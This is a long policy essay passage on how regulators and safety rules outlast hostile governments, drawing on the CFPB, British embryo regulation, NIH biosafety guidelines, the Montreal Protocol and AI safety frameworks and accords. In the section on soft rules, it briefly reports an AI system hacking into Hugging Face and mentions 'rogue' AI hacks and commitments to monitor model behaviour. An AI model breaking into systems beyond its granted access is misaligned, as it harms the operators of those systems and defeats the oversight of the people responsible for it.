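The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had unusually strong protections from political pressure. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to supervise lenders and enforce consumer finance law. The act gave the bureau a single director, who served a five-year term and was removable only for cause, and let it draw its money from the Federal Reserve instead of the annual budget.

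The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau first lost its director's protection against being fired at will. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give that protection to a lone director with so much power. On his first day in office, Biden used the ruling to force out Trump's director, and Trump fired Biden's in February 2025. Having one director then made the bureau easier to take over. Board members from the previous administration could at least have objected, but the bureau had no board, so its acting director, the White House budget chief Russell Vought, controlled it alone.

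The bureau's funding lasted longer. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled, by seven votes to two, that Congress may fund an agency in this way. Dodd-Frank had capped the yearly transfer at 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for rising costs. But in July 2025 Congress cut the cap to 6.5 per cent, using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

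The funding also depended on the bureau's director. The Federal Reserve must transfer whatever the director decides the bureau needs, so a director who wants the bureau to stop working can request no money. An earlier acting director requested none for one quarter in 2018, when the bureau had savings to spend.

In 2025 the administration went further and argued that the bureau could not lawfully request money from the Federal Reserve. Under Dodd-Frank, that money comes from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which the Justice Department interpreted as profits. The Federal Reserve had been losing money since September 2022, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *District court refuses to modify preliminary injunction against CFPB* (2025). If it took in $100 billion and spent $110 billion, for example, there would be nothing to transfer under the department's interpretation.

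Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected Trump's attempt to halt funding for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in December 2025, writing that it "would be tantamount to closing what is left of the Bureau" (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). A second judge reached the same conclusion in March 2026 in a suit by three community groups (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds*, 2026). In September a third judge called the attempt unlawful and unconstitutional (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026).

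Lawsuits slowed the staff cuts too. The administration had earlier tried to dismiss up to 90 per cent of the workforce. In June 2026 an appeals court stopped it from immediately cutting about two thirds (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans*, 2026). The trial court then paused the dispute until 60 days after the Senate confirms a new director or until 3 January 2027, whichever comes first (Orrick, *District court grants partial stay of CFPB reduction-in-force litigation pending director confirmation*, 2026).

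The Senate's power to confirm directors was a weaker check. In November 2025 the administration nominated a little-known budget official, which let Vought stay for another 210 days. A spokesperson reportedly admitted that this was the purpose (National Mortgage News' *Trump picks Brian Johnson, former CFPB No. 2, to lead bureau*). The next nominee, Brian Johnson, told senators in July 2026 that the bureau was "a creature of statute" and that he did not intend to eliminate it (Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB director nominee Brian Johnson won't endorse eliminating the CFPB* (2026)). In September the banking committee sent his nomination to the full Senate on a party-line vote.

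By then the bureau was doing little of its old work. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, an audit from December 2026, found that the bureau had closed 83 per cent of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57 per cent of its enforcement cases. It had started one enforcement case under its new priorities, down from between 8 and 56 a year in the past. Almost 40 per cent of its staff had retired or resigned since January 2025. The bureau told GAO that it wanted to reduce the burden on companies and stay within its legal authority. A new administration may reasonably choose different cases, but so steep a fall in activity is hard to explain as a change of emphasis.

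The bureau would still count as a survivor in Lewis's data. It survived mostly because it had statutory duties that plaintiffs could enforce, including a staff union, community groups, 21 states and the District of Columbia. The courts could keep the bureau open and funded but could not make its leaders want to investigate.

### A British authority that outlived a plan to abolish it

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority had weaker formal protection but has fared much better. It licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos. It also administers the 14-day rule, which forbids keeping an embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation, not counting time in a freezer. At about that point an embryo develops the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's layout, and can no longer split into twins.

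Political opinion on embryo research reversed sharply before the rule became law. A committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the 14-day limit and a licensing authority in 1984. The following February the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned the research, but it ran out of time. Scientists, patients' groups and doctors campaigned for the research over the next five years and set up a voluntary licensing body in the meantime. In April 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow the research.

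The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 itself sets the 14-day limit, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison. Ministers appoint the authority's members, usually for a few years at a time. The authority can refuse a licence but can't extend the limit, so a change in its membership can't loosen the rule.

In 2010 a new British coalition government set out to save money by closing public bodies. It planned to split the authority's work among other regulators, mainly the one that inspects hospitals. Parliament gave ministers the power to do so in 2011. Most respondents to a consultation opposed the plan, and in January 2013 ministers dropped it and ordered a review of the authority's efficiency instead. The same government abolished or merged well over a hundred other bodies, so leniency toward regulators alone doesn't explain why the authority survived.

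The authority's best protection was probably that clinics and laboratories needed it. Creating or storing an embryo outside the body without a licence is a crime, so somebody had to issue licences. Scientists also valued a regulator that could reassure the public about controversial work. By contrast, the CFPB's supporters were mostly scattered borrowers, and the companies it supervised could keep lending without it.

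The fate of an American board shows how much this mattered. In 1979 the federal Ethics Advisory Board proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research, before Warnock's committee existed. The government let the board lapse in 1980. Federal rules still required the board's approval before the government could fund research on in vitro fertilisation, so it funded none until Congress removed the requirement in 1993. Private clinics needed no approval and carried on, so only researchers seeking federal grants depended on the board, and they were too few to bring it back.

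The comparison is somewhat too favorable to the British design. The 2010 plan would have moved the authority's duties elsewhere but kept the 14-day rule, whereas the CFPB's opponents wanted less regulation. No British government since 1990 has tried to repeal the rule, so nobody knows whether the authority could withstand an attempt.

The rule has also begun to fit the science less well. In 2016 scientists grew embryos for almost 14 days, which had been impossible when Parliament chose the limit. In November 2024 the authority recommended extending the limit to 28 days, but it can only ask Parliament to act. Researchers can also build embryo-like structures from stem cells, which the Act did not anticipate.

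### Does insulation protect the public or the regulator?

The objection to independent agencies is that they free officials from the voters as well as from a hostile President. If an agency makes a serious mistake, voters can't dismiss its members, and the President can say he had no control over them. Roberts makes this argument in *Slaughter* and adds that officials who escape the President often become more obedient to Congress. In support he quotes Justice Kagan, who wrote something similar as a law professor in 2001 but joined the dissent in 2026.

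Others worry more about industry influence. In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein argued that independent commissions start out vigorous, lose public attention and end up protecting the businesses they regulate. This is Coffee's cycle inside a single agency. An AI agency looks especially vulnerable to it, because a few companies employ most of the experts and pay far more than a government can. A commissioner who hopes to work for one of those companies afterwards could use a long term to favor it.

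FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power* reports that Slaughter defends independence as a way to decide cases on their facts and says the ruling lets Presidents replace watchdogs with "lapdogs". The stronger reply to Bernstein is that presidential control doesn't stop an industry from capturing a regulator. An industry that can win over one President no longer has to persuade a board. The Treasury, which is fully under the President's control, exempted nearly every company from the Corporate Transparency Act. Voters can punish a President for that, but they judge him on his whole record, and few will hear about the exemption.

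Legislators can reduce the risk of capture while keeping the agency insulated from politics. The British embryology law bars doctors and researchers in the field from chairing the authority and limits them to a minority of its members. An AI law could do the same with people who have recently worked for frontier developers, and bar commissioners from joining those companies for several years after they leave office. These limits would leave fewer experts eligible to serve as commissioners, so the agency would need good technical staff below board level.

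The objection to independence is strongest when an agency can stop a company from releasing a model. A board appointed in a panic might block harmless models for years, and a later, calmer government could not stop it. The objection is much weaker when the agency only tests models and publishes the results, since a biased finding does less damage and outsiders can check it.

### What an AI regulator could still have

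Removal protection was only one part of the bundle, and *Slaughter* leaves most of the others lawful.

| Protection | Position in the United States in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Removal protection for rule-makers and enforcers | Unconstitutional, with the Federal Reserve as an exception | The President can dismiss them at will |
| Fixed terms | Lawful | The President can cut them short |
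| Seats for both parties | Limits remain in statutes | The President can leave seats empty |
| Own funding | Lawful | Congress can cut it, and a hostile head may not ask for it |
| Own lawyers | Lawful | The President can dismiss whoever directs them |
| Job protection for career staff | Partly intact | The President can reclassify posts |
| Duties that outsiders can enforce in court | Lawful | Judges can order action but not enthusiasm |

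Some protections are customs that never had a firm legal basis, and they restrain only Presidents who want to keep them. Gorsuch notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission has no formal removal protection in its statute, although Presidents and courts long acted as if it did. For decades Presidents also left independent agencies out of the White House review of regulations, until Trump ended that custom for many of them by executive order in 2025.

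Legal protection for agency staff is weakening too. Civil service law makes most federal employees hard to dismiss, but it exempts positions that involve making policy. In 2026 the administration applied that exemption to tens of thousands more positions, according to Gorsuch. An AI tester whose results might lead to a new rule could plausibly hold one of those positions. Congress could have some tests done by universities or national laboratories, whose employees the President can't fire, though he might cancel the institutions' contracts.

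Congress could also separate finding facts from enforcing rules. *Slaughter* left open whether Congress may insulate bodies that use no executive power, and it cites an earlier case that treated powers "of an investigative and informative nature" as a possible aid to the legislature. GAO works this way. It belongs to Congress, and the President can't dismiss its head, who serves for 15 years. A similar office could test frontier models, investigate accidents and publish its findings even if the enforcement agency ignored them.

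This design has limits. If a developer refused to cooperate, the office would probably need the Justice Department to sue. The courts have not settled how much an insulated investigator may do, and the dissenters in *Slaughter* thought the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents, was now exposed. Congress can also turn against its own experts. In 1995 it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science for more than twenty years.

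For the hypothetical reporting duty, it is safest to assume that a hostile President will one day choose the head of the safety office. The statute could automatically give the office a fixed sum each year and let outsiders sue if it stops publishing its tests. The US AI Safety Institute had no removal protection, but it survived the 2025 political swing because the new administration found its work useful.

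If Congress does give an agency power to block models, it should decide in advance what happens if a court strikes down the agency's independence. Otherwise, that power would probably pass to the President, who could use it to favour some developers over others. Congress could write the law so that a ruling like this ends the blocking power but leaves the reporting duty in place.

Other constitutions allow stronger protection. EU treaties guarantee the independence of the European Central Bank, and EU law requires national data protection authorities to be completely independent. Hungary ended its data protection commissioner's term early when it replaced his office in 2012, and in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this broke EU law. The European Commission itself, rather than an independent regulator of this kind, enforces the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models.

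British law has no equivalent of the *Slaughter* rule, so Parliament can protect a regulator's members from dismissal, but it can also remove that protection at any time. Ministers can also influence a regulator in other ways. In January 2025 they pushed out the chair of the competition regulator because they wanted it to do more for economic growth, and replaced him with a former head of Amazon's British business.

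Even writing an agency's independence into the constitution may not protect it. Mexico's constitution guaranteed the autonomy of its competition, telecommunications and transparency regulators. In 2024 the governing coalition won the two-thirds majority it needed to amend the constitution, and abolished all three.

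## How long do voluntary codes and funding conditions last?

American rules on genetic engineering have lasted fifty years without a federal statute, while Mexico's regulators lost a protection written into the constitution. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, issued the American rules in 1976 as a condition of its grants. A university that breaks a funding condition can lose its money, whereas a company that breaks a voluntary code usually risks only its reputation. Both kinds of rule apply only to those who agree to them, by taking the money or making the promise.

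### From Asilomar to the 1976 guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment, and in July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest work.

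About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most recombinant DNA experiments could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk, and that a few should wait. An NIH committee, later called the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, turned these principles into detailed guidelines, which NIH issued in June 1976.

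The guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory bench, to P4, a sealed suite with airlocks and filtered air. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. The middle of its three grades required that no more than one bacterium in 100 million survive outside the laboratory. Laboratories could partly substitute one kind of containment for the other. To copy DNA from primates, for example, a laboratory could use a P4 suite, or a P3 room with an even weaker strain. NIH prohibited some experiments, such as copying the genes for botulinum toxin.

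The NIH guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, but other federal agencies soon adopted them and many companies said they would follow them. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT in July 1976, and in February 1977 it made the guidelines compulsory for every laboratory in the city, including private ones.

NIH did enforce the condition. Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost several federal grants after he tried in 1980 to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approval.

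### How the guidelines loosened

By 1978 the alarm had faded. Experiments and expert reviews suggested that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut and was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. In December of that year, new guidelines lowered the containment levels for many experiments and exempted several classes. They also added more nonscientists to the committee and set a procedure for later changes, in which NIH would publish each major proposal for comment, the committee would advise, and the NIH director would decide. By January 1980 most work with the standard strain needed only P1.

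In 1981 David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, and another scientist proposed making the guidelines purely voluntary. The committee rejected the idea in February 1982, partly because members feared that cities and states would respond with rules of their own. Two months later NIH replaced the prohibitions with a requirement for special approval.

The committee then turned to gene therapy trials, but the Food and Drug Administration also regulated them, and in 1997 NIH took away the committee's power to approve them. Two years later Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial. Investigators found that researchers running similar trials had failed to report hundreds of serious side effects to NIH. In 2019 NIH ended the committee's review of individual trials and gave it a new name and a broader advisory role.

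The guidelines remained in force after the committee lost its authority. A funded institution must still register a local biosafety committee, report significant accidents within thirty days and get NIH's approval before lowering containment, according to a comparison published by NIH (2026). In August 2026 the agency proposed a replacement that would extend the rules to natural pathogens and toxins, and would cover all such biomedical laboratory work at any institution that takes NIH money, regardless of who funds the experiment (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). The new rules would let local committees authorize one or a few members to approve some low-risk work, and would no longer cover genetically modified plants. The comment period closed on 19 October.

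### Did easy revision keep them alive?

Making the 1976 recombinant DNA guidelines a condition of funding rather than a law probably helped them last. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in the late 1970s and passed none. If it had written the 1976 containment levels into law, researchers would soon have been working under precautions that most experts thought excessive, and they would have had good reason to attack the whole law. Under the guidelines, they could ask for a lower containment level for one kind of experiment and usually get it.

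But the recombinant DNA guidelines may have lasted for other reasons. No recombinant organism caused an epidemic, and scientists came to agree about the risk. Universities and companies also preferred one set of national rules to different rules in every city. By the early 1980s the guidelines asked very little of most laboratories, so their survival is weak evidence that a demanding version would have lasted.

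In the same field, federal rules on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous are the best reason to doubt that easy revision is enough. They are also funding conditions and easy to revise, but they have changed direction repeatedly.

### Five changes in twelve years

In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered bird flu so it could spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters of such "gain-of-function" research say it shows which natural strains to watch and helps design vaccines. Opponents say one escape from a laboratory could start a pandemic. The US government responded in 2012 by telling funding agencies to identify research that could be misused. A notice in the Federal Register (2014) extended that duty to the institutions doing the work.

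Those mild review duties stayed in place for over a decade, but the rules on the most dangerous experiments did not. The table shows how the rules changed for a federally funded laboratory that wants to test whether a mutation helps flu spread between mammals.

| Date | Federal action | What changes for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Pause on new funding for such work on flu, SARS and MERS | It gets no new money, and officials ask it to stop current work |
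| December 2017 | Case-by-case review | It can apply again, but a health department committee examines the project first |
| May 2024 | A single policy for two categories of risky research, due to start a year later | It must also check its work against a wider definition and report twice a year |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | It must suspend the work |
| July 2026 | Ban on federal funding | It cannot get federal money for the experiment |

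The 2014 pause followed accidents in which federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. It stopped 21 projects, though NIH later let ten of them continue. According to COGR, an association of research universities, the 2024 policy sent work on potential pandemic pathogens, its stricter category, to a departmental committee and required a report every six months. Trump signed his order on 5 May 2025, one day before that policy was due to start. The order told officials to revise or replace the policy, after universities had spent a year setting up procedures for it.

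The order gave officials 120 days to write the new version, but they took more than fourteen months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires a researcher applying for funding to state in writing whether her project could fall under the ban. If it might, a new national board reviews it, normally within 90 days. If she unexpectedly creates a more dangerous pathogen, she must stop and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. A laboratory that fails to report this can lose its federal life science funding for up to five years.

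NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept projects that had stopped in 2025 on hold until the agency set its own requirements, which were due by mid-November. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) put the number of these projects at 40 in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable.

ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the government's health preparedness office, presents the ban as one clear standard replacing several complex and subjective ones. Scientists quoted by 虎嗅网 disagree. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believes it is meant to frighten people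 away from infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology's chief strategy officer said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

Lipsitch's complaint carries the most weight because he shares the policy's aim. The ban covers any biological agent, and applies if an experiment might, for example, change which hosts the agent infects and "could result in significant negative societal consequences." A researcher can't easily tell beforehand whether an experiment meets that description. The 1976 guidelines were also written in alarm, but they specified which kind of lab and which strain to use.

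These last two changes came from an administration that was loosening rules on chemicals and, in 2025, on AI. Many of its officials believed that the Covid-19 pandemic had begun with a laboratory accident, so they wanted tighter rules on this subject. A swing in opinion can tighten an easily revised rule as readily as loosen it.

The two sets of biology rules differ more in who changed them and how than in how easily officials could change them. A standing committee that included outsiders debated the recombinant DNA guidelines in public and changed them a piece at a time, as evidence came in. The White House made the big decisions about research on dangerous pathogens and tended to replace the whole policy. It also had a harder problem, because the evidence never settled the argument over the benefits and dangers of this research.

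### Company safety frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with AI Safety Levels modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that succeeded P1 to P4. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. In each framework, the company names dangerous capabilities, tests its models for them, and promises stronger safeguards if a model has any of them.

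Anthropic's safety framework affected how it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company could not rule out that the model would help somebody with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, so it applied its third safety level, with tighter protection against theft of the model and filters to block questions about such weapons. But eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer required protection against some sophisticated insiders.

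Anthropic's most demanding promise in the original policy was that if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, it would stop training stronger ones until the safeguards caught up. In February 2026 the company removed that unilateral commitment. Under the new version, it promises to report publicly on risk at regular intervals and to publish a plan for improving safety. The policy separately lists measures that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should take but does not promise to take alone.

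Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company would let the least careful ones set the pace, and might leave the world less safe. It said tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also said some safeguards planned for the highest levels, such as protecting a model against theft by a powerful state, were probably beyond any single company. In 2023 it had hoped governments would turn measures like these into law, but the US government had moved in the opposite direction.

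Critics replied that a promise to stop matters only when stopping requires a sacrifice, and that Anthropic had dropped its promise just as that time approached. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found the change understandable but took it as a sign that society was unprepared. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without any single point setting off an alarm.

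Anthropic's argument about competitors is plausible, but the company also had competitors in 2023, so it could have made the promise conditional from the start. OpenAI had already added a similar condition to its framework in April 2025, which lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In Anthropic's favor, it withdrew the promise openly, and a promise that a company would not keep is dangerous if governments rely on it.

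The pause commitment lasted about two years and five months. The company that would have had to pause could also rewrite the rule. Under the NIH guidelines, by contrast, a laboratory that found P3 containment too expensive could argue for P2 but could not approve the change itself.

### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Some reports name SpaceX in place of xAI, which it bought in February 2026. The commitment's four points are controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems, outside assessment, and an independent board committee to review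 progress.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way of enforcing it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start. Duball calls it a stopgap in place of federal legislation, which Trump opposed and Congress was deadlocked on.

The Super Intelligence Force, the task force in charge of the accord, has no authority from Congress (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In October it still told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their models, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

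The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the task force agreed on those reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to convene the board committee.

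Deadlines make it easier to see who has kept a promise. A journalist can ask each company in January for its auditor's name. But *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the companies face no penalty for missing the deadlines. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire one in December, give it little access and still meet its own deadline.

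The task force's chairman may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have such a body, which can fine or expel its members. It works because federal law requires most brokers to join and the SEC supervises it. Without a similar law, an AI company that disliked a ruling could leave.

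Several of the same companies signed another set of promises almost at once, the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles in Scotland. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* counts ten principles. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft all signed. Overlapping promises will more probably let a company point to whichever one it has kept, though a second audience could make it more embarrassing to back out.

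### What makes a soft rule last

Most university biologists depended on the funder behind the NIH guidelines. Buyers can put the same kind of pressure on companies. Some companies that make synthetic DNA check their orders so that nobody can buy the genes of a dangerous virus by post, but checking costs money and a careless rival can charge less. Under a new federal policy, grant recipients must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that meet its requirements by 13 July 2027, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a bulletin for researchers. Careful screening then helps suppliers keep these customers.

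The U.S. DNA screening policy covers only federal grantees. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress would have to act to cover other buyers. The ban on dangerous pathogen research has the same gap. According to the policy that set the ban, stopping all such work would take a statute. Until then, a privately funded laboratory may run an experiment that a federal grant cannot pay for.

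No funder has comparable power over frontier AI developers, which raise most of their money from private investors and customers. The government could refuse to buy models from any company that doesn't report dangerous test results, and large banks or hospitals could insist on an audit. Either condition might persuade a company with many such customers to comply. A developer that sells mainly to the public could ignore both, and a later administration could remove the government's purchasing condition as easily as an earlier one added it.

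Professional habits outlast any one administration, but they take years to form. The guidelines required universities to set up local biosafety committees, which came to have their own staff, forms and training courses. A student who learned to ask for approval in 1980 might have been running a laboratory in 2000 and expecting her own students to do the same. Dropping the rules would have meant dismantling the committees and undoing these habits.

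The safety teams and auditors due by the end of December could start something similar in AI. Their weakness is that the company employs the team and pays the auditor. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models, but that these went unheeded. Months later, one of the company's systems hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Staff with good habits need someone outside the company they can take a problem to, or at least a manager who cannot overrule them.

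A legislature can also turn a soft rule into law, as Cambridge's city council did in 1977. The rule had already been drafted and the local universities knew how to comply with it, so the council only had to make compliance compulsory and add some supervision. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened in the city in 1982, so the ordinance evidently did not drive the industry away.

In 2025, California similarly required large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. The law makes it riskier to break a promise quietly. But a company may still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law left Anthropic free to drop its pause commitment. To make such a promise last, a legislature would have to write the minimum into the law and let companies revise only what they promise beyond it.

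## Who keeps a rule alive when the national government turns against it?

A rule can outlast its own government's hostility if someone else has both a reason to defend it and the power to do so. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik looked for such defenders of American reforms that served the general public but had no strong interest groups behind them. He found that reforms last when they change the institutions that make policy and lead firms and citizens to invest in the new arrangement. He told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that durable policies also tend to weaken and divide their opponents.

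### A reform that lasted and one that did not

Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which routes American airlines could fly and what they could charge. Congress then ended those controls in stages, and the board closed at the end of 1984. *How to sustain reforms*, Kelman's review of Patashnik's book, summarises why the change lasted. Closing the board removed an advocate for the old system. Airlines that had done best under regulation went bankrupt, while new ones appeared and invested in route networks suited to open competition. Restoring the old controls would have required building a new agency against the wishes of companies that owed their business to the reform.

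The Tax Reform Act of 1986 fared worse. It cut the top rate of income tax from 50 to 28 per cent and paid for this by closing many exemptions. George H. W. Bush had been vice president when it passed, but after winning the presidency in 1988 he pushed for new corporate loopholes, as Patashnik and Zelizer point out in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*. Congress's tax committees had kept their power to grant exemptions, and lobbyists still sought them. Ordinary taxpayers each gained a little from a simpler system, but few had made investments that depended on its staying simple.

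Airline deregulation is an awkward model for a safety rule, because it let new companies make money, whereas a safety rule usually costs companies money. Like Olson, Patashnik expects policies with scattered beneficiaries and concentrated costs to struggle, and a duty on frontier AI developers fits that description. He also told the Niskanen Center that programmes are most vulnerable in their first decade, when they have a 4 to 5 per cent chance each year of being altered or ended, according to research by Berry, Burden and Howell. A new safety rule therefore needs allies early, before there has been time to show that it works.

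### How the Montreal Protocol gained defenders

The treaty that protects the ozone layer is the best example of a safety rule with such allies. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the layer, which blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s.

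Expert panels must report to the treaty's members at least every four years on the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes. Members can then tighten the schedule for any chemical the treaty already covers. They normally do this by consensus, but a two-thirds vote is enough if it includes majorities of both the developing and the industrial countries. The change binds every member about six months after formal notice, without new ratification. In 1990 members replaced the planned 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996 for industrial countries. Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

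Congress linked American law to this process in 1990. If the treaty's schedule for a chemical becomes faster than the American one, the Clean Air Act requires EPA to speed up the American schedule. A tighter international schedule can therefore bind American factories without a new statute.

The treaty also restricts members' trade in the listed chemicals with non-members. A country that stayed out to keep making CFCs would have lost most of its foreign customers, and one that imported them would have lost its suppliers. A fund set up in 1990 helps developing countries pay for the switch to substitutes.

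Manufacturers had their own reasons to support the Montreal Protocol. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had cut its research on substitutes around 1980, when new American controls looked unlikely. It resumed the research in 1986, when controls looked likely, and came out in favour of international limits. The substitutes cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. DuPont and its rivals had once resisted regulation, but after they built factories to make the substitutes, repeal would have hurt them.

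In 1995 Tom DeLay, one of the leaders of a new Republican majority in the House, introduced a bill to repeal the US ban on making CFCs. The bill failed, and the phase-out went ahead. Countries have now eliminated about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying chemicals the Montreal Protocol covers, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by around 2040.

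### The 2016 extension in American politics

Many of the substitutes were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016 the treaty's members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut HFCs by more than 80 per cent over roughly thirty years. Because this amendment added new chemicals to the treaty, each country had to ratify it. Trump won his first presidential election a few weeks later, and his administration never sent the amendment to the Senate.

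American manufacturers had already developed the next generation of coolants and wanted the amendment. Thirteen Republican senators urged Trump to submit it to the Senate in 2018. In December 2020 Congress put a similar phase-down of HFCs into a large spending bill, which he signed, and in 2022 the Senate approved the amendment itself, 69 to 27. In 2025 EPA proposed relaxing some rules on which equipment could use HFCs, but the statute sets the overall schedule. When Trump directed the United States to leave the UN climate convention in January 2026, he did not withdraw from the Montreal Protocol.

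The CFC treaty had advantages that an AI agreement would lack. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and for most uses they could offer customers a substitute that worked nearly as well, whereas no one sells a harmless substitute for a frontier model.

### California's emission rules and their limits

A state can also keep a rule alive, but how well it can do so depends on where its legal authority comes from. Federal law generally bars states from setting emission standards for new cars. Since 1967 it has made an exception for California, which already had its own standards, but the state needs a waiver from EPA. EPA must grant the waiver unless it makes certain findings, such as that California has no compelling need for separate standards. Since 1977 other states have been able to copy California's standards, which gives carmakers a reason to design cars sold nationwide to meet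 them.

The first Trump administration withdrew part of a waiver in 2019, and Biden's restored it in 2022. In December 2024 EPA granted a waiver for a California rule requiring all new cars sold in the state to be zero-emission vehicles by 2035, with some plug-in hybrids counting as zero-emission. Congress then canceled that waiver and two others for trucks under the Congressional Review Act, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, even though GAO and the Senate parliamentarian had advised that the Act did not apply to waivers. Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June 2025.

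California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that Congress had misused the Act. Unless a court sets the resolutions aside, California cannot enforce the three sets of standards, and EPA cannot approve substantially similar ones without a new law. The resolutions did not affect California's older waivers.

Carmakers were unreliable allies, because investment leads a company to defend a rule only if the rule protects that investment. During the first Trump administration, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen, BMW and Volvo agreed with California to meet tighter limits than the federal ones, while General Motors and Toyota sided with the administration. In 2025 the industry's main association lobbied for the cancellation, although its members had spent billions on electric cars. Drivers could still choose petrol, and carmakers risked penalties if too few of them chose electric, whereas DuPont's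 customers had to buy substitutes once CFCs were gone.

California's AI law is more secure in one respect because it needs no federal waiver that an administration could withdraw. The Congressional Review Act doesn't apply to state laws either, and an ordinary bill to override them would usually need 60 votes in the Senate.

### How California passed SB 53

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, undergo yearly audits and be able to shut the models down. Eight of California's members of Congress intervened in the debate, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He then consulted experts, Bommasani and colleagues, who gave him the phrase "trust but verify", meaning that developers should design their own safety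 practices and disclose enough for others to check them.

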